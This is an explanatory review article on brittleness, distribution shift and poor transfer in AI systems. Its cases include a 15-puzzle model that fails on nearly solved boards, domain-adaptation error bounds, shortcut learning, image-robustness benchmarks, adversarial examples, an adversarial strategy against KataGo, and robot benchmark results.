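# Brittleness and Poor Transfer in AI Systems: Evidence, Measures and Teaching

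## What brittleness and transfer mean

An AI system is brittle if it does a task well but performs much worse after a change to the input or setting that would not make the task much harder for a person. Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Both concepts concern the difference between the cases developers use to train and test a system and the cases it encounters later.

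### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest puzzles

The science writer Aatish Bhatia built a small model whose brittleness is easy to see and fairly easy to explain (*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, 2026). The model plays the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

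Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols of a sentence give the starting board, each later symbol gives the tile that moves, and the full stop marks the puzzle as solved. A conventional "teacher" program solved a million randomly chosen boards in this notation. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in those sentences, using no other training data.

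Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by a different route and failed on two, for a success rate of 99.9%. Memorization cannot explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training boards covered about 0.00001% of them.

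The next test was a board one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move, which loses the game. On an already solved board, where the right output is just the full stop, it also kept making moves and lost. The model had assigned more than 97% probability to its first wrong moves, so its probabilities gave no sign of the errors. A person learning the puzzle would master these boards long before the scrambled ones.

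### Why the test missed it

The explanation is that easy boards are rare. In *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, Korf and Schultze (2005) counted all 10,461,394,944,000 solvable boards by their distance from the goal, meaning the smallest number of moves that solves each one. Only three boards, the solved board and its two neighbours, are within one move of the goal. Within 20 moves there are 3,418,020, or about one board in three million. *15-Puzzle Optimal Solver* (Kociemba, 2024) gives the average distance as 52.59 moves.

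A million random training boards therefore contain, on average, about 0.33 boards within 20 moves of the goal, and the chance that Bhatia's training set held none is roughly 72%. For the 3,000 test boards, the expected number is 0.001. Even if "easy" means needing fewer than 30 moves, the training set would still contain only about 79 easy boards, and the test set would probably contain none.

An average score weights the accuracy on each kind of case by how common that kind is. If one kind makes up one in three million cases, total failure on it lowers the average by one part in three million, while the smallest change that a test of 3,000 boards can measure is one part in 3,000. The 99.9% figure was therefore accurate for random boards but carried almost no information about easy ones.

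Boards one move from the goal were familiar from training, but the model received them in a new form. Every training solution passes through such a board just before it ends, so the training sentences contained the right reply about a million times. But that reply always came after a run of earlier moves, and the first sixteen symbols of a sentence almost never spelled out such a board.

### The vocabulary

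A *training distribution* is the range of cases from which a system's training examples are drawn, together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter as much as the range. In Bhatia's experiment, every solvable board was possible, including the solved one, but some were so improbable that they hardly ever appeared. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it later meets. Bhatia caused one by deliberately choosing easy boards instead of drawing boards at random.

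Cases like the training cases are *in-distribution*, and cases unlike them in some specified respect are *out-of-distribution*. The term is vague unless that respect is specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines out-of-distribution failure as failure on inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training". Read literally, that phrase also describes Bhatia's 3,000 test boards, but the model solved nearly all of them even though all of them were new to it. The boards it failed on differed from the training boards in one particular respect, their distance from the solution.

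A shift does not always cause failure, either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes something close to the reverse of Bhatia's experiment. A transformer (the network design that GPTs also use) trained on chain problems that needed at most four steps went on to handle problems of up to eleven. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a worse result on different tasks. Output was near-perfect within the trained range, but performance fell sharply outside it, especially when the depth of a problem's structure changed. Training on written-out reasoning steps almost always reduced that drop. The effect of a shift seems to depend on the task, the training examples and the direction of the shift, so a report that a model "fails out of distribution" is not very informative without those details.

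A system is *robust*, the opposite of brittle, if it keeps its performance under a stated set of changes. Bhatia's model is robust when one random board replaces another but brittle when a nearly solved board replaces a random one, so a claim that a system is "robust" cannot really be checked unless it lists the changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, to mean safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks. That is a reasonable goal, but it is much harder to measure than performance under one named change.

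*Jagged capability* is strong performance on some tasks with unexpected failure on similar or easier ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that these failures surprise people because, in humans, one skill is often a fair guide to related skills. Someone who can solve a heavily scrambled 15 puzzle can also finish one that needs a single move. People make the same inference about machines without noticing, but it is false for Bhatia's model.

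### Robustness, transfer and adaptation

The word "generalization" covers at least three different questions, and a good result on one is often taken as an answer to the others.

A system is robust if it keeps its performance when the input changes. To test this, the experimenter changes the input while keeping the model and task fixed, then measures the drop in score. Bhatia's test on nearly solved boards is one example.

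Transfer is the effect of learning one task on a system's performance at a related task. For the puzzle model, the related task might be a three-by-three grid, or the same grid with a different goal. A good score on that task would not be enough to establish transfer, because a model without any 15-puzzle training might have scored just as well. The difference between the two models' scores measures the transfer. When the earlier training lowers the score, researchers call the effect negative transfer.

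Adaptation is the speed at which a system learns something new. It is best measured by the number of examples or attempts the system needs, not the percentage of answers it gets right. For example, one could add nearly solved boards to Bhatia's training data, a few at a time, and count how many the model needs before its errors stop. François Chollet's benchmark ARC-AGI tests adaptation by teaching a small skill in each question and then requiring the test-taker to use it. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of the people behind the test said that it measures the ability to learn within a narrow domain, and that a good score does not amount to human-level general intelligence.

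A model can be robust but transfer less well. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess model with 270 million adjustable numbers and gave it positions very different from those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found strong moves in unfamiliar chess puzzles. This is good evidence of robustness, and it contrasts with Bhatia's result even though the chess model also learned by imitation. The researchers then tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and is therefore closer to a related game. The model adapted its strategy only in basic ways and played worse than programs that search explicitly through possible moves, though the gap was smaller in games against people on the website Lichess.

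### How developers train language models

Bhatia's model went through only the first stage of the training that commercial language models receive. In this stage, called pre-training, the model gets a passage of text with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, "deserved" should get a high probability after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", and "grapes" a very low one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network, to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Commercial models then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers,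 each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare several answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

Each stage has its own training distribution, and outsiders can rarely inspect any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers disclose little about their training data. This makes brittleness harder to study. Anyone with Korf and Schultze's table can work out how rare a given board was in Bhatia's training data. With a commercial model, an experimenter can show that performance fell after a change, but usually cannot prove that the changed inputs were rare in training. Distribution shift is then only an inferred explanation, though often a plausible one.

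### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

The puzzle model is a narrow system, built for one task. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose systems that perform many kinds of task, and they can often reach a solution in ways a narrow system cannot. Math Misery?'s blog post *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (September 2026) gives an example. The puzzle is a board of 91 numbered hexagons, and the solver must fill all but the centre with a chain of paths, each adding up to 20. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT gave up on the same prompt, possibly because it ran out of time. Bhatia's model could not have written a program, because its entire output consists of 17 symbols.

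A narrow model's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to those of general-purpose models. But the puzzle shows how a network that imitates its training data can do very well where the data are plentiful and poorly where they are scarce, regardless of what people find hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which larger models answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States correctly, and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the questions may have differed in more than the amount of available text, but the gap is in the direction this mechanism would predict.

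### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems on equal terms. GSM8K, for example, has more than 8,000 elementary-school word problems, while FrontierMath has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Mitchell objects that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system could handle a simple variation on the same questions. A system may get an answer right by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. It may also benefit from contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.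 Bhatia's 3,000 boards are in effect a small benchmark with no contamination, but they still gave a misleading impression of the model because they came from the same distribution as the training boards.

### Capable models that still fail

Today's general-purpose models have solved major open problems in mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been unsolved for more than half a century. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, quoted in Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, found the proof surprisingly short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, is therefore out of date in listing mathematics that needs novel insight among the things such systems could not do. These models are clearly capable,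 but where they fail, and how much, is still an open question.

In the same week, the screenwriter John August (2026), in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, described several days of watching leading models do very badly at this children's pastime. Performance is also uneven within mathematics. In February 2026 a blogger looked for digits A to E, with A not zero and repeats allowed, such that ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The sum simplifies to 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E, and working by hand finds seven solutions. ChatGPT missed some of them, according to Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026). These informal trials by single users establish that such failures happened in 2026, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

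## Theory: why a system trained on some data can fail on other data

The standard guarantees in machine learning concern new cases from the same distribution as the old ones. If a finished model is tested on n cases drawn independently at random from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its error rate on those cases is likely to be from its average error over the whole distribution. The chance of a gap larger than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For the 3,000 random boards in Bhatia's test of the sliding-puzzle model, the gap is at most 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Guarantees based on training error work similarly but need more data, because training picks whichever rule does best on the sample.

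The proof assumes that the test cases come from the distribution in question. If users bring cases from a different distribution, the calculation is still correct, but the error rate it describes no longer matters to them.

### A bound on error after a shift

What can replace that assumption? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from the mail of current users and then has to work for a new user. The current users' mail is the *source* and the new user's mail is the *target*. Their bound is

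εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ

- h is the filter, a rule that gives each message one of two labels. H is the set of all rules the learning method could have produced.
- εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) are the filter's error rates on the source and the target.
- d measures the distance between the two distributions of messages. Any two rules in H give different labels to some share of the source messages and some share of the target messages. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d.
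- λ is the error of the best single rule for both users: the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one rule in H achieves.

Suppose the filter mislabels 5% of the current users' mail. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old and new mail disagree on 10% of the old and 30% of the new, so ½d is 20 points. The best joint rule mislabels 1% of the old mail and 3% of the new, so λ is 4 points. The filter's error rate on the new user's mail is then at most 5 + 20 + 4 = 29%, though it could be as low as zero.

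The proof compares the filter with the best joint rule. On the target, the filter can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two differ. The rate at which they differ on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there, and this rate is at most ½d higher on the target. Adding the joint rule's target error gives the bound.

Researchers can estimate the distance from unlabelled messages by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, the distance is probably small. Estimating λ, however, requires correct labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt an old classifier.

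But a large λ can make a filter fail. A new user might receive exactly the same mix of messages as the current users but disagree with them about 40% of those messages. The distance is then zero, but λ is at least 40 points, and a filter with 5% source error must get at least 35% of the new user's mail wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the general result that if two possible targets need different rules, no method that learns only from source data can guarantee low error on both.

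### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a new user who works at a bank gets many honest messages about money transfers, which were rare in the training mail. Bhatia's nearly solved boards were also a covariate shift, since the rules of the puzzle had not changed.

*Label shift* occurs when the frequency of each answer changes but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of honest mail. If half of all mail is spam, about 95% of flagged messages are spam. For a user whose mail is only 2% spam, that figure drops to 27%. Overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.9%, so reporting accuracy alone would hide the problem.

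*Concept shift* occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. For example, one person wants a shop's newsletter and another considers it spam. The user who disagreed about 40% of messages is an extreme case.

In the bound, covariate shift increases d and concept shift increases λ. Label shift usually affects both, because an ambiguous message is more likely to be spam when spam is common. A developer can detect covariate shift from unlabelled data, but needs labels to detect a pure concept shift because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

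### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because it learned one rule in training when a different rule would have worked well in both settings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but not in unusual places, such as on a beach.

Training favours the background over the animal's shape when the background predicts the label more accurately. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common. The background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of training photos, while the model can read the animal's shape correctly in 90%. A method that maximizes accuracy using only one of these cues will choose the background.

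Using both cues does not improve accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, the cues disagree in 14% of photos, and the background is right in about two thirds of those, so the most accurate policy is to follow the background every time.

The accuracy of this rule always equals the share of photos in which background and label agree. If agreement falls to 50%, the model does no better than chance, and if it falls to 5%, so does the model's accuracy. A rule based on shape would have stayed 90% accurate throughout. Testing the model on photos held back from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because the background agrees with the label in 95% of those too.

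A million more photos with the same pattern would not change the choice, and Geirhos and colleagues report that much larger datasets still contain many shortcuts. A different mix of photos would change the choice, because in this example shape becomes the better cue once agreement drops below 90%. That happens if photos with random backgrounds replace a little over a ninth of the training set.

Several rules can fit the same training data perfectly, so accuracy does not always determine which one a network learns. In an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, every training image showed either a star or a moon, and the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner. Location, shape and the number of white pixels could each separate the two perfectly. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. A convolutional network,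 which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depended on the network's design as well as its data.

Such networks can generalize to inputs very different from their training data, but in ways nobody intended. For example, some image classifiers label abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty, although the patterns look nothing like a guitar to most people.

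### Underspecification

In the cow example, the data favour the background, so every copy of the model should fail in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies cases in which the data do not determine which pattern a model learns. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Those models may behave very differently after deployment.

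Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet under the standard epidemic equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first scenario and under 5% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on an arbitrary starting value for D.

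The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photos was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

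Still, 2.4 points is small next to an average loss of 56 points. All the copies did badly on pixelated photos, and the seed mostly affected how badly. The variation was more striking in BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of it to rate how similar two sentences were. Every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. But the versions differed more in how closely their gender associations for jobs matched the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who retrains a model could therefore get nearly the same test score but noticeably different behaviour.

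### How much the bounds predict

The cow and camel photos also let us compare the domain-adaptation bound with the actual error. Let H contain only the background rule and the shape rule. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time both before and after the shift, so λ is 20 points. The two rules differ on 14% of the training photos. On the new photos, they differ on 50% when agreement between background and animal falls to 50%, and on 86% when it falls to 5%. So ½d is 36 points in the milder shift and 72 in the more severe one.

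| Background agrees with label | Rule | Actual error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of new photos | Background | 50% | 61% |
| 50% of new photos | Shape | 10% | 66% |
| 5% of new photos | Background | 95% | 97% |
| 5% of new photos | Shape | 10% | 102% |

Under the severe shift, the bound is nearly exact for the background rule but useless for the shape rule, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The distance is the same for both rules because it comes from the worst pair in H, whichever rule the model uses. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, gives this as the reason the bound is loose. Real networks can represent far more than two rules, which makes the problem worse.

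Ben-David and colleagues found this problem when they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was book or DVD reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. But more distant sources did lead to higher error, so the theory was useful for ranking sources even though it didn't realistically estimate the error.

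In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) get more useful error bounds by studying one model at a time. They train a second classifier, the critic, to match the model's answers on old data and contradict them as often as possible on new, unlabelled data. If the critic contradicts the model on 1% of old cases and 20% of new ones, the estimated rise in error is at most 19 points. This assumes that the true labels do not produce a larger rise than the critic does. The bounds held in nearly all their image tests, including some where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the estimates by no longer rewarding the critic for contradicting the model on new cases that resemble old ones. Rosenfeld and Garg note that no bound on error after an arbitrary shift is possible without some assumption.

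Measurements have sometimes predicted the size of a drop in accuracy better than theory has. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image models' accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with their accuracy on shifted data, more so than domain-adaptation theory would suggest. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for one set of tissue images.

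Very broad training data makes it easier for a model to have a low average error and still fail on some parts of the data, as happened with the sliding puzzle. If a user's cases are a typical sample of a slice that makes up a share w of the training distribution, the model's error on them is at most its average error divided by w. With an average error of 1%, this limit is 10% for a slice that is a tenth of the data. For a hundredth of the data, it is 100%, which rules out nothing. One person's work usually makes up far less than a hundredth of a general-purpose model's training data.

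### Formal models of jagged capability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model of this local unevenness. All possible tasks lie along a line. The AI system has the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between neighboring points. The true answers wander randomly between those points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error is zero at either end, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average. Users see the system's overall quality but not where the gaps are.

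Gans compares an AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Similarly, a larger AI system can make fewer errors overall and remain just as uneven in relative terms. A user who can tell where the system is reliable may benefit from it even if its average error is too high for someone who can't.

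The conclusion about scale depends on new knowledge arriving at random points. Developers could make the gaps more even by collecting data for known weak spots, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres also disappears if a benchmark samples tasks in the same proportions as users encounter them. The model offers an explanation of how jaggedness could persist despite growth, but it is not evidence that jaggedness must persist.

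In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) prove that capabilities grow unevenly if training updates concentrate on some of them. This is close to true by definition, since they measure an update's concentration by how much it changes each capability. They also predict that early concentration leads to later jaggedness, which is more informative but still needs to be tested experimentally.

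*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports experiments on a task small enough to check completely. A network reads boards made of four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. The total in slot 1 determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The mode affects how likely the next board is to be low, neutral or high, and the network has to predict these probabilities.

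After a network was trained on these predictions alone, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which are never needed for the task, the figure fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10%. The average prediction error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that uses only the current board. Yet on some specially constructed histories, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, as large an error as getting the mode's on/off state wrong would produce. In a later set of three networks, nearly all misclassified boards had slot 1 totals close to a cutoff between categories.

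Gaps in the training data cannot fully explain these failures. Tsiokos kept the training data the same but gave networks the exact totals in two different formats. The networks misread at most 2 of 24,435 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Further training could also destroy what a network had already learned. After a single update aimed only at better predictions, three networks that had computed all the totals perfectly were right on 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences, though gentler updates did less damage.

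These networks had only about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and each condition had three runs. In one follow-up, Tsiokos examined 42 histories on which the networks failed and could not find the cause of 19 of those failures. Experiments on the much larger models in everyday use are needed to learn whether they fail for similar reasons.

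## Experiments that change the images, scenes or opponents a system meets

Image classifiers were the first systems to undergo many brittleness tests. The best now do well on most of the early tests, but robots still show large drops in performance.

### Photographs

In the 2010s, researchers mostly compared image classifiers on ImageNet, whose usual test set has 50,000 photos in 1,000 categories. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a version of this test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and digital noise, each applied at five strengths. The accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 fell from about 76% on the clean photos to about 39% on the corrupted ones.

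Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in the human ratings used to select the new photos had made them harder to classify. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. A lower score on a new test set may therefore partly reflect harder images.

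For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, placing them in odd positions and unexpected rooms and shooting from unusual angles. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photos than on ImageNet.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected data shifts that occur in real use. A tumour-detection model was 93.2% accurate on tissue images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% accurate on images from a new hospital. For a model that identified species in wildlife camera photos, a score that counts rare and common species equally fell from 47 to 31 when the cameras were in new places. On satellite images from later years, a model was 32.3% accurate in the region where it performed worst, compared with 48.6% for a model whose training data included such images.

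Later models have removed much of this loss. ImageNet-C measures error on a scale where a classifier from 2012 scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, and the largest model in *DINOv3*, by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), scored 19.6. *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), reports accuracy of 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet score is probably the highest partly because that test has fewer categories. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) reached about 96% accuracy on the new hospital in WILDS.

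### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found a correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data, which they called *accuracy on the line*. On a graph with original accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, the points representing the models lie close to a single line for many shifts. A model can therefore do better on shifted data simply because it is a better model overall.

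*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines *effective robustness* to separate that general improvement from real gains in robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its accuracy on the original data.

For example, suppose ordinary models that score 60% on the original photos score 46% on the new ones, and those that score 70% score 57%. The line rises by 1.1 points for every point of original accuracy, so it predicts 68% for a model that scores 80%. A model with exactly those scores loses 12 points, less than the 14 points lost at the bottom of the line, but its effective robustness is zero. A model that scores 70% and then 63% has an effective robustness of 6 points. (In practice, researchers usually rescale the axes before they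 fit the line, because the relationship bends near 0% and 100%.)

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques for making models robust gave little or no effective robustness to naturally occurring distribution shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes improved it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a much clearer exception. It learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected on the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 to ResNet-101's 64.3%, and 72.3% on ObjectNet to ResNet-101's 32.6%. If ResNet-101 is close to the trend line for ordinary models, CLIP's effective robustness was about 6 points on ImageNetV2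 and 40 points on ObjectNet.

When the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet's training photos, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributed CLIP's advantage mainly to its varied training images and only a little to the captions. This leaves open whether CLIP handles unfamiliar views well or whether its training data included so many odd views that ObjectNet was not very unfamiliar. The distinction matters for predicting how CLIP would handle images unlike anything on the web, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a working classifier.

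### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. The change is often too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photo that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The new photo looked the same, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

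Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. A simple classifier might multiply each input number by a weight, add the results, and answer "cat" if the total is positive. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number is between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photo gets a total of +3, which the logistic function converts to about 95% confidence in "cat".

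An attacker now changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by about 5.9. The new total is −2.9, and confidence in "cat" falls to about 5%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so here it would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attack's effect. A model can therefore do well on noisy photos and still fail on a photo with changes that are much harder to see. Modern networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over small changes for the same method to work.

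The main defence is to include such attacks in training. This helps, but models still make more mistakes under attack, even on small, simple images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a model with about 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories, and more than 90% without an attack.

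### Odd play against a superhuman Go program

An opponent's moves can make a game-playing system fail, much as altered pixels can make an image classifier fail. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes another program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly in general and lost to human amateurs.

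The winning method was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then slowly surround the ring that KataGo had formed. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late, and so lost a large part of the board. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, so the attack did not depend on superhuman precision. A plausible explanation for KataGo's mistake is that strong players rarely build such rings, so few came up in its games against itself.

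In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a version with a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three versions, mostly with variations on the same idea. Stopping a known attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from an attacker who can adapt, even in a game with simple, fixed rules.

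### Robots in simulation

Many robot arms now run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, train it on recordings of robots, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want done. Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, because a person often has to steer the arm through each one.

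LIBERO is a common benchmark of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading models score close to the maximum, with published averages from 94.4% to 98.9% in the scores collected in *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the scenes and retested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and the average for all ten. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of an openly available model, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

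| Change | What differed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the outside camera | 59.7 | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Starting pose | Joint positions of the arm at the start | 37.2 | 6.6 | 30.5 |
| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
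| Background | Surface of the table, walls or floor | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.5 |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 76.7 | 79.4 | 50.8 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1 | 70.4 | 60.9 |

These two models lost 11 and 15 points under new lighting, and 60 and 88 points with a new starting pose. Both changes leave the task the same, but a new pose or camera position alters the relation between the camera image and how the arm has to move. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though some were fairly large. For example, the camera could move to twice its original distance. The averages combine these larger changes with much smaller ones, such as turning the camera by two degrees.

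When the outside camera was moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that also used a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 59.7% of tests, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. When the researchers blacked out the outside view, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. The wrist camera probably explains much of the resistance to new lighting, since its close-up view changes less.

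Rewording the instructions lowered success only slightly, partly because some models hardly used them. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still reached for the soup. The models had learned to link the scene directly to a movement. A small drop after a change is therefore evidence of robustness only if the system was using what changed.

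### Learning where things are

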